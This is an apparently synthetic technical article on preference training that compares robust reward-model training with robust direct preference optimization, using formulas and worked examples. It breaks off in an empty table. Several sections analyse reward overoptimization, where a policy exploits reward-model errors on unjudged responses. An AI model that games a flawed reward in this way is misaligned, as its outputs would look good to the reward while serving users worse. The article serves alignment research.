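# Distributionally Robust Reward Modeling and Robust Direct Preference Optimization Compared

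## Two routes from human preferences to a trained model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text (the prompt) and assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers first train it to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on example answers. In preference training, which comes next, annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses of the better kind more probable. Picking the better response is easier than writing one, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct answer to imitate, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

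There are two main routes from these judgments to a trained model. The two-stage route, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model, a network that scores each response, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The direct route trains the language model on the judgments themselves, without a separate reward model; its best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). On either route, the judgments are a limited sample, and the model's eventual users may ask different things or want different answers. Distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst case in a range of plausible data, is one way to guard against that mismatch, and researchers have applied it to both routes.

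### From one comparison to a reward model

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response, from the model Flan-T5-XXL, is only the name Jacob Zuma. The other, from GPT-4, gives the name Cyril Ramaphosa and includes advice to check a recent source, since political positions change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response, and a preference dataset contains many comparisons.

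To turn comparisons into scores, both routes normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

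Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons.

The reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one is the margin. Training a reward model means choosing its parameters so that the margins in the dataset come out large and positive. The loss does this by penalizing each comparison according to how improbable the model makes the annotator's actual choice. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, it reads

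$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the expectation is an average over the dataset. A margin of 2 costs 0.13, a margin of 0 costs 0.69, and a margin of −2, where the model has the order backwards, costs 2.13. In practice the reward model is a language model too, with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next word.

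### From the reward model to a policy

The second stage trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It starts from the reference policy, usually the model as fine-tuning left it, and looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

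The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeats a cycle many times in which the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes the high-scoring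 ones more probable.

The problem has an exact solution on paper. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential factor in its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy favours the response with the higher reward by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, and by about 55 to 1 at β = 0.25. A one-point error in the reward model can therefore almost determine which response the policy gives when the penalty is weak, but matters much less when the penalty is strong.

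### What DPO removes

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that nobody has to. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the logistic loss produces the DPO loss:

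$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with a different margin. It replaces the two scores from a separate network with how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each response relative to the reference policy. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin is β times log 4, which is 1.39 at β = 1 and only 0.14 at β = 0.1. With a small β, the policy has to move much further to reach the same loss. In this sense, a smaller β allows stronger optimization on this route too.

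DPO thus drops the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning loop, and the need to generate responses from the policy during training. It reduces training to an ordinary classification problem on a fixed dataset, but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, β, and the reference policy. One difference that matters for robustness is that PPO scores newly generated responses at every step, whereas DPO computes its loss only on responses already compared in the dataset.

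### Training against the worst case

Both losses are averages over the comparisons in the dataset, and minimizing an average is sensible if future comparisons will look like past ones. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives up that assumption. It asks for the model whose expected loss is smallest under the worst data distribution within some distance of the training data:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q:\;D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]$$

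Here θ is the model's parameters, z is a comparison, ℓ is its loss, and P̂ is the distribution of the training data. The ambiguity set of radius ρ contains the distributions Q within distance ρ of P̂. When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training. The literature often describes the inner maximum as an adversary who picks the data after seeing the model.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses the same formula for both routes. With the reward-model loss, the formula gives a robust reward model, and with the DPO loss, it gives robust DPO. The paper's two-stage version also has a robust second stage, which maximizes the penalized reward under the worst nearby distribution of prompts. The two-stage route can therefore be made robust at two points, and the direct route at one.

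The choice of distance D matters as much as the radius, because it determines which changes the adversary can make. Three kinds of set, which the literature calls balls, recur:

- A total variation ball limits the share of probability that can move from some comparisons to others. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight.
- A KL ball uses the same divergence as the penalty on the policy, but here it compares two distributions over data. It also reweights comparisons, in a smoother way, and it can never give weight to a comparison that has none in the training data.
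- A Wasserstein ball limits the cost of transporting probability from one comparison to another, given a price for each change. The adversary can therefore alter the data, for instance by swapping a prompt for a similar one or by flipping a label. If every change costs the same, as Jian and Yang (2026) note in *TPO*, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation.

Four equally weighted comparisons with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4 have an average loss of 0.5. In a total variation ball of radius 0.25, the adversary moves all the weight of the first comparison onto the fourth, which raises the loss to 0.825. A KL ball of radius 0.17 gives almost the same loss, 0.83, but keeps all four comparisons, with weights of roughly 0.14, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.52. In a Wasserstein ball where flipping a label has distance 1 and no other change is allowed, a radius of 0.25 permits one flip among the four.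 The most damaging flip is on the first comparison, where the model is most confident. It raises that comparison's loss from 0.1 to 2.35 and the average to 1.06. Radii are therefore not comparable between methods that use different balls.

For total variation, Mandal and colleagues reweight one small batch of comparisons at a time. They find the worst weights for the batch within the radius, multiply each comparison's gradient by its weight, and take an otherwise normal training step. In the example, training would focus mostly on the fourth comparison, which is useful if that comparison represents a kind of request that will be common in use. But a wrong label also tends to produce a high loss, so this focus would be harmful if the annotator had clicked the wrong button.

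*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant called Dr. DPO, whose inner maximum is over the log-likelihood of the labels rather than over the loss. Although it is called distributionally robust, it gives more weight to comparisons the model already fits and less to those it gets wrong, which is best-case reweighting in the terms of the formula above. This suits a dataset with many mislabelled comparisons, but it does not protect a minority of comparisons that are difficult and correctly labelled.

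### Four places where training and use can differ

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a comparison as the product of the probability of the prompt, the probability of each of the two responses given the prompt, and the probability of the label given the prompt and both responses. Each factor can change between training and use. No factor describes a fourth kind of change, because it happens only once training is under way.

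1. The prompts. Annotators may have judged mostly general questions, while users ask for code or mathematics.
2. The labels. A different population may prefer different answers to the same prompt. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists differences between annotators, selection bias and drift over time as causes. Plain error belongs here as well, including the errors of AI judges that stand in for people.
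3. The response pairs. The two responses in a comparison usually come from the fine-tuned model. A dataset built with another model contains other responses, with other faults for annotators to notice.
4. The new responses that the trained policy itself produces. Training moves the policy away from the model that wrote the compared responses, and it may end up writing answers that are rare in the dataset or absent from it.

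Robust methods differ in which parts of the preference data they allow to shift. Xu and colleagues place one ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels, so all three can shift together. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that this lets the adversary put weight on very unlikely prompts or responses, which makes training too cautious on the data the model does see. They confine the adversary to the labels because, they argue, collecting more data resolves uncertainty about prompts and responses but not disagreement and error among annotators. Jian and Yang use separate balls for the prompts, the labels and the mix of user groups. They keep the response pairs fixed because the dataset determines them in advance.

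The fourth place is harder for all of these methods because reweighting comparisons provides no information about responses that appear in none of them. As Liu and colleagues explain, optimization pushes the policy toward responses with a high predicted reward, including those whose reward the model overestimates. A reward model can therefore predict held-out labels very well and still fail on the responses that the second stage makes more likely.

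### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

When that failure becomes severe, training reaches a point past which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, present it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it in essentially the same way and note that earlier work found the same rise and fall in direct methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit.

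Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of human judges. The gold model labels a synthetic dataset, smaller proxy reward models learn from those labels, and the experimenters train a policy against a proxy while tracking the policy's gold score. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies between 3 million and 3 billion; Aouad and colleagues use a gold model of 70 billion. This design makes overoptimization easy to observe, but "true quality" in these experiments is another learned model's score, which has none of the inconsistency of real annotators unless the experimenters add noise.

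In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the greatest achievable improvement grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises it by roughly a quarter. This slow growth explains the interest in other means of protection, either DRO or methods that act on the reward itself, such as combining several reward models or subtracting a penalty where the estimate is unreliable.

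DRO in its usual form guards against changes in a set of comparisons, but users receive the output of a policy. The policy is derived from the comparisons through a reinforcement learning stage or, in DPO, a formula that stands in for one, so protection gained on the comparisons may not carry through. The two routes can be compared by which of the four places they use to protect the final policy, how much average quality they lose, and how much computation and tuning they need.

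## Theory: when robust reward training and robust DPO give the same policy

Under ideal conditions, robust reward training and robust DPO give the same policy, and robustness on the preference comparisons carries over to it. The proof uses only the closed form of the optimal policy. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, and any difference between the two methods must come from those departures.

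### The two robust problems have the same solutions

Take any reward r, and let π_r be the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. As in the derivation of DPO, β times the log-ratio of π_r to the reference policy equals r up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so the two margins coincide:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

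Both losses apply the function −log σ to this margin. The reward r and the policy π_r therefore have the same loss on each individual comparison, which is a stronger property than having the same average loss. If the losses agree on each comparison, their averages agree under every distribution Q of comparisons, including the worst one in the ambiguity set:

$$\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_R(r;z)\big] = \max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_r;z)\big]$$

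Searching over rewards also reaches the same policies as searching over policies directly. Any policy π that gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce is π_r for the reward r = β log(π/π_ref). A reward with the smallest worst-case loss therefore yields a policy with the smallest worst-case DPO loss, and every robust DPO solution comes from such a reward. If both methods use the same data, β and ambiguity set, with exact optimization and unrestricted models, robust reward fitting followed by ordinary reinforcement learning has the same solutions as robust DPO. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball, so it holds for total variation, KL and Wasserstein balls.

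The equivalence is between sets of solutions. Comparisons do not determine the reward of a response that appears in none of them, so many reward functions can tie for the smallest worst-case loss, and two training runs can end at different ones. When the model is unrestricted, the best margin m does not depend on the penalty strength β. β matters only when m is converted into the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference odds between the two responses by e^{m/β}.

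### A worked example

Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, A and B, and 70% of raters prefer A. If m is the margin of A over B, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -0.7\log\sigma(m) - 0.3\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is smallest where σ(m) = 0.7, at m = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Now put a total-variation ball of radius 0.1 around the data. The adversary can move a tenth of the probability from one label to the other, so the share of raters who prefer A can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Against a positive margin the most damaging choice is 0.6. This choice raises the loss by 0.1 times the difference between the loss on a B label and the loss on an A label, and that difference is exactly m. The robust loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the margin, as long as the ball does not reach a unanimous split:

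$$L_{\mathrm{robust}}(m) = L(m) + \rho\,|m|$$

At ρ = 0.1 the minimum moves to σ(m) = 0.6, or m = 0.405. Robust reward training produces this number as a difference in scores, and reinforcement learning then turns it into odds. Robust DPO reaches the same odds directly. With a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the results are:

| Radius ρ | Worst-case share preferring A | Margin | Probability of A at β = 1 | Probability of A at β = 0.1 |
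|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.70 | 0.9998 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.983 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.201 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.040 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the worst-case split. At β = 0.1 it raises the odds of that split to the tenth power. A radius of 0.1 then roughly halves the margin and cuts the policy's odds from about 4,800 to 1 to 58 to 1, but A still appears 98% of the time. At a radius of 0.2 the slope of the penalty matches the pull of the data toward A, so the margin becomes zero and the policy falls back to the reference. Under strong optimization, the radius therefore has little effect on the policy's behaviour until it nears the raters' lead over an even split (here 20 points), and the preference disappears completely once the radius reaches that lead.

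Kim and colleagues obtain a similar penalty for DPO. Around each pair's label probability q, they use a chi-squared ball containing every probability p with (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ. The worst-case share for the favoured response is then q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or zero if that is negative. In the example, a radius of 0.048 lowers the share from 0.70 to 0.60. They prove that the robust loss equals the DPO loss plus a term that is largest when the raters are divided and the model is confident.

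A ball around the whole dataset can behave differently. Suppose there is a second, equally common prompt on which 95% of raters prefer one response, and the total-variation radius is still 0.1. The adversary raises the loss most by moving probability from the most common label on this clear prompt to the rarest. In the robust solution, the 95/5 split becomes 75/25 and its margin falls from 2.94 to 1.10, while the contested 70/30 prompt keeps its full margin of 0.847. With the per-pair ball of radius 0.048, the majority share falls to 0.90 on the clear prompt and 0.60 on the contested one. Robust reward training and robust DPO agree in both cases. Which prompts are protected depends only on the ball, and a ball around the whole dataset may not protect the prompts where raters disagree.

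Most preference datasets hold one label per pair. Kim and colleagues note that their ball then shrinks to a single point and the robust loss becomes the plain DPO loss, unless one first softens the labels, for example by replacing 1 with 1 − ε. Reweighting with a total-variation or KL ball can also have no effect. If no labels conflict, an unrestricted model can push every loss toward zero, and reweighting zero losses doesn't raise their average. (A Wasserstein ball that permits label flips avoids this, since it can introduce a label that the data lack.) Reweighting therefore has an effect only when labels conflict or when the model cannot, or does not, fit every comparison. In the second case the equivalence may no longer hold.

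### Limited models

The equivalence still holds for restricted models if the restrictions match, meaning that the policies available to DPO are exactly the optimal policies of the rewards available to the reward model. Linear models can satisfy this condition. If the reward is ω·φ(x, y) for features φ, and the reference policy is proportional to exp(θ_ref·φ(x, y)), then the optimal policy has the same form with θ = θ_ref + ω/β. Limits on the size of the parameters can still break the match. A policy with parameter θ corresponds to a reward with parameter β(θ − θ_ref), so at small β a cap on θ allows only small reward margins. Mandal and colleagues assume linear rewards on one set of features and log-linear policies (the exponential form above) on another, with separate caps, which does not guarantee a match. There is also no reason to expect a match between two neural networks when one outputs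 a score and the other outputs probabilities for the next word.

A small example shows the effect of a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Suppose 80% of the comparisons concern technical questions, on which 90% of raters prefer a terse answer to a warm one. The other 20% concern personal questions, on which 90% prefer the warm answer. The reward model can score the two topics separately, but the policy must give a terse answer with the same probability on every prompt. The reference policy gives terse and warm answers with equal probability, β is 1, and the radius is 0.1 in total variation.

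Robust reward training pulls both 90/10 splits to 80/20, which gives terse answers a margin of 1.39 on technical questions and −1.39 on personal ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning then averages these margins over the prompts to get 0.83, so the policy is terse 70% of the time. Robust DPO with the same kind of policy depends only on the pooled share of raters who prefer terse answers. The adversary lowers that share from 0.74 to 0.64, so the policy is terse 64% of the time. Without robustness, the policies would be terse 79% and 74% of the time, respectively. The results differ because the two-stage method averages margins while DPO averages labels, and these averages differ whenever one setting has to serve prompts with different margins. Neither result suits people with personal questions, who prefer warm answers and need a more flexible policy rather than a larger radius.

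### Inexact reinforcement learning

The second stage never reaches its exact optimum, and a simple identity gives the price of stopping short. Write J_r(π) for the expected reward r under π minus the KL penalty. Then

$$J_r(\pi_r) - J_r(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big)$$

A reinforcement learning run that comes within ε of the best penalized reward can therefore return any policy whose divergence from π_r is at most ε/β. For a fixed ε, a smaller β lets the policy be further from π_r.

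In the 70/30 example at β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the robust reward chooses A with probability 0.983, and the policy from ordinary training chooses it with probability 0.9998. Under the regularized objective with the robust reward, the ordinary policy scores only 0.0016 below the optimum. At β = 1 the gap is 0.022. When β is small, an error of a few thousandths of a reward unit in the second stage can therefore erase everything that robust reward training achieved, and inspecting the learned reward would not reveal it.

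DPO has no second optimization that can fail, but its training can also stop too early. To reach a margin of 0.405 at β = 0.1, it must shift the log-odds between the two responses by 4.05, ten times as far as at β = 1. A run that ends before that leaves the policy closer to the reference, which looks like extra caution but does not come from the radius.

### Prompts in the second stage

Reinforcement learning needs no labels, so the two-stage route can train the policy on prompts that no annotator has judged. For an unrestricted policy, the choice of prompts makes no difference as long as it includes every prompt that matters, because the best distribution over responses to a prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. On prompts without comparisons, however, those rewards are the reward model's extrapolations. DPO cannot train on such prompts, so its behaviour there depends on how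 the policy network generalizes, and the two methods may extrapolate differently.

The robust second stage of Mandal and colleagues has the objective

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[v(\pi;x)\big], \qquad v(\pi;x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

where D ranges over prompt distributions near the training one. For an unrestricted policy this changes nothing. The policy π_r maximizes v(π; x) on every prompt separately, so v(π; x) ≤ v(π_r; x) for every x and every π. Averaging preserves the inequality under any D, and taking the minimum over D preserves it again. The ordinary solution π_r is therefore a robust solution at every radius. The only new thing robustness can bring is ties: if the worst-case D ignores some prompts, a policy that answers those prompts badly scores as well as π_r.

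Robustness to prompts matters only when prompts compete for limited parameters, as in the example with terse and warm answers. If the reward model centres its scores on zero for each topic, a policy that leans terse has a lower value on personal questions, so the adversary raises their share of prompts from 20% to 30%. The share of terse answers then falls from 70% to 64%, which is a desirable kind of protection for a minority of prompts.

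But the adversary picks prompts by the level of v, which depends on a constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot determine. The reward model can add 2 to the score of every response to a personal question without changing the loss on any comparison. The personal questions then look like the easy ones, so the adversary moves weight to the technical questions, and the share of terse answers rises to 75%. This hurts the minority further instead of protecting it. Subtracting the reference policy's average reward on each prompt before computing the weights would remove the problem. Robust DPO does not have this problem because the DPO loss contains only margins.

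### What the convergence theorems cover

Mandal and colleagues prove three convergence theorems for these robust problems. With a linear reward, robust reward training brings the expected worst-case loss within order ε of its minimum in about 1/ε² steps, each on a batch of roughly 1/ε² comparisons. The batches must be large because the algorithm chooses the worst-case weights inside each batch, which underestimates the true worst case by order √(log n / n) for a batch of n comparisons. Robust DPO has the same rates for log-linear policies, with constants that depend on β and the reference policy's log-odds. For the robust second stage, they analyse natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. It brings the worst-case penalized reward within order ε of the best in the policy class in only about log(1/ε) steps, but it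 needs batches of order 1/ε⁴.

None of the three results bounds the final policy's value under the true reward. The results for the reward model and robust DPO concern the loss on comparisons. The second-stage result takes the reward as given, so it holds even if that reward is badly wrong. The paper does not show that a small worst-case loss implies small reward errors on the responses the trained policy produces, which is needed to connect the two stages.

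Such a bound would also need a term that depends on the radius. In the 70/30 example, unlimited data and perfect optimization give a robust margin of 0.405, while the margin that describes the raters is 0.847. Driving ε to zero brings training closer to the robust solution, which by design differs from the best policy for these raters. DRO's guarantee is about predicting labels. The worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on any future comparisons drawn from inside the ball.

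Another problem is that no batch size satisfies the conditions of the theorem on the second stage once ε is small. The theorem assumes that the adversary gives every prompt in the batch a weight of at least q_min, and it requires a batch size n of at least a constant times 1/(q_min²ε⁴). The n weights sum to one, so q_min cannot exceed 1/n, and n must then be at least a constant times n²/ε⁴. A total-variation adversary usually violates the assumption on the weights anyway, because it takes weight from the prompts with the highest values first. With 16 prompts and a radius of 0.1, it leaves the top prompt with no weight. The team's experiments also used a reweighted PPO instead of natural policy gradient, and the theorem does not cover that method.

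Xu and colleagues point out that the guarantees of Mandal and colleagues concern the loss, and they prove a stronger result for their own versions of robust DPO, which use Wasserstein and KL balls. For log-linear policies, if every distribution in the ball covers the features well enough, the error in the estimated policy parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is now the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many comparisons. Log-linear policies with similar parameters behave similarly, so this result applies to the policy itself. However, the error is measured from the robust optimum, and how far that optimum is from the best policy for the actual users remains an open question.

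### Is DPO already robust to its reward?

Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO is DRO applied to the reward, so that it has some robustness built in. They begin from the second stage of the two-stage route, written with a constraint instead of a penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\le\eta$$

This has the same form as the inner maximum in DRO, with the reference policy in place of the training data and the reward in place of the loss. Its solution is π_ref·e^{r/β}, up to normalization, where β falls as η grows. They conclude that DPO protects against pointwise noise, their term for low-quality text in the data used to train the reference policy, and that a noisier reference policy needs a smaller β.

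The algebra is right, but here the learner maximizes the reward and no adversary lowers it, whereas in DRO an adversary maximizes a loss that the learner then tries to minimize. An adversary with the same ball would choose a policy proportional to π_ref·e^{−r/β}, which favours the responses with the lowest reward. Wu and colleagues nearly concede this in an appendix, where they describe the maximization in DPO as "aiming for maximal reward" and remark that DRO traditionally maximizes a loss.

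The 70/30 example shows how little protection this kind of radius offers. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises η from 0.08 to 0.69, close to its maximum of log 2, and raises the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.9998. By their account the policy at β = 0.1 is far more robust, yet a mistaken preference for A would damage it more. Their formula relating β to η, β = √(Var(r)/2η), with the variance taken under the reference policy, holds only for small radii. It gives 1.04 where β is 1, but 0.36 where β is 0.1.

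Their experiments on this point support a narrower claim. They degraded the fine-tuning data that produced the reference policy but left the DPO comparisons intact. On film reviews with entirely low-quality fine-tuning data, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1. This is expected, since moving away from a bad reference policy should help if the comparisons are trustworthy. When they instead flipped 40% of the labels in the comparisons, lowering β did not bring performance back to that of a model trained on clean labels.

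There is a true worst case inside the KL penalty, but it works in the opposite direction. A duality formula for the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \min_{\Delta:\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r-\Delta\big]$$

where Δ(x, y) is the amount by which the learned reward overstates the value of a response. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case reward over this set of possible errors. The set grows with β. On a single response the largest overstatement it allows for is β log(1/π_ref(y | x)), which for A in the example is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 0.1. A smaller β thus means less protection against a wrong reward. By the equivalence, ordinary DPO and ordinary reward training followed by reinforcement learning have this protection in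 equal measure, and DRO on the comparisons acts in addition to it, by shrinking the margins before β turns them into odds.

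## Theory: reward errors on responses nobody compared

DRO on comparisons shrinks the margins between responses that annotators judged. But reinforcement learning can also raise the probability of a response they never judged, because the reward model gives it a high score that no data support.

### One unseen response

Suppose a prompt has responses A and B, whose reward margin robust training has reduced to 0.405, and a response C that appears in no comparison. The reference policy gives the three equal probability, and β is 0.5. The reward model scores A at 0.405, B at 0 and C at 2. The scores for A and B are right, but annotators would have put C at −1. The optimal policy for the learned reward gives C about 94% of the probability, A 4% and B 2%. Compared with the reference policy, it raises the average learned reward from 0.80 to 1.90 but lowers the average true reward from −0.20 to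 −0.93.

Reweighting the comparisons cannot correct this. The loss is a weighted sum over comparisons, and C's score appears in none of its terms. Changing that score from 2 to −1 or 20 leaves the loss the same under every set of weights, so the worst-case loss doesn't change either. In this example, DRO slightly increases C's share. With the ordinary margin of 0.847 and the same scores for B and C, A would score higher and C's share would be 89%.

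A response can have this problem even if annotators compared it with something. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider a prompt whose responses fall into two groups and are compared only within each group. Adding any constant to every score in one group does not change the Bradley–Terry loss. Such groups can arise when a team collects helpful answers in one batch and refusals in another, or when raters compare answers with written-out reasoning only with each other. If annotators compared C only with a fourth response D, the data would determine the margin between C and D but not their scores relative to A and B.

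In a real reward model, responses share parameters, so reweighting the data can change C's score in either direction. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length and accuracy. On one prompt the two responses differ by one unit of length, and 70% of raters prefer the longer. On an equally common prompt they differ by one unit of accuracy, and 95% prefer the more accurate. Ordinary training gives length a weight of 0.85 and accuracy a weight of 2.94. Robust training with a total-variation ball of radius 0.1 around the whole dataset keeps the length weight at 0.85 but cuts the accuracy weight to 1.10, as in the earlier example of a clear and a contested prompt. An unseen response that is one unit longer and one unit less accurate than its alternative then scores 2.10 below the alternative after ordinary training, but only 0.25 below after robust training. If the reference policy gives the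 two equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 picks the less accurate response 1.5% of the time after ordinary training and 38% of the time after robust training.

### What DPO does about the unseen response

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no score of 2 for reinforcement learning to exploit. But the DPO loss depends only on the odds between compared responses, so in the example every policy that favours A over B by 2.25 to 1 has the same loss. One such policy gives A 47%, B 21% and C 32%. Another gives A 4%, B 2% and C 94%, which is the policy that reinforcement learning produced from the faulty reward model. Robust DPO with a reweighting ball also gives these two policies the same loss.

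The network determines which of these policies training reaches. If each response had its own adjustable logit (the number the model turns into a probability), the gradient on C's logit would be zero, because the normalizing constant cancels in the odds between A and B. Starting from the reference policy, training would raise A's logit and lower B's by the same amount, which gives the 47/21/32 policy. C's implied reward would then be halfway between A's and B's. But a language model shares its parameters across responses, so a step that raises A's logit can also raise C's.

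DPO therefore removes the systematic pressure toward a wrong score but adds no information about C. It also never generates responses during training, so a rise in C's probability would go unnoticed unless someone sampled from the policy separately. In the two-stage route, the policy generates C during training, which is how the reward error harms the policy, but this also lets developers collect judgments of C.

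### How far a Wasserstein ball reaches

A Wasserstein ball can in principle do more than reweight comparisons, because some balls let the adversary replace one of the responses in a comparison. The sets of Kim and colleagues change only the labels, and those of Jian and Yang keep the response pairs fixed, so neither can reach C.

Suppose the ball does allow replacements, and that replacing A or B with C uses d units of the adversary's budget while flipping a label uses 1. The adversary can then take a comparison in which A beat B and replace B with C. If C scores 2, this raises the loss from 0.51 to 1.78, a gain of 1.27, while flipping the label gains only 0.405. The replacement gains more per unit of budget if d is below about 3.1, and training against these invented comparisons then lowers C's score until that advantage disappears. At d = 1, C's score stops falling at 0.81, which still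 gives C 61% of the policy's probability. At d = 5, a replacement gains more per unit than a flip only if C scores above 2.9, so training leaves its score of 2 unchanged.

The ball thus limits how steeply the reward can rise with distance from the judged responses, but distant responses can still have large errors. The invented comparisons also take their labels from A and B, so they are informative about C only if responses that are close under the chosen distance are also similar in quality. This may not hold, since deleting "not" from a sentence barely changes its wording but can reverse its meaning. An algorithm also has to search all possible texts for the damaging replacement, which is much harder than computing weights for a batch of comparisons.

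### Ensembles as sets of rewards

Other safeguards act on the reward directly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combine their scores R₁, …, R_k in one of three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{low}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

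The last formula subtracts an uncertainty penalty, the variance of the members' scores times a weight λ.

Suppose three members agree on A and B but score C at 3.5, 2 and 0.5. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1.5. Taking the lowest score gives C a reward of 0.5, as does the variance penalty with λ = 1, and C's share of the policy falls to about 46%. C is still the most likely response, ahead of A at 38%. The table shows C's share under each rule and two cases in which the protection fails.

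| Members' scores | Mean | Lowest member | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
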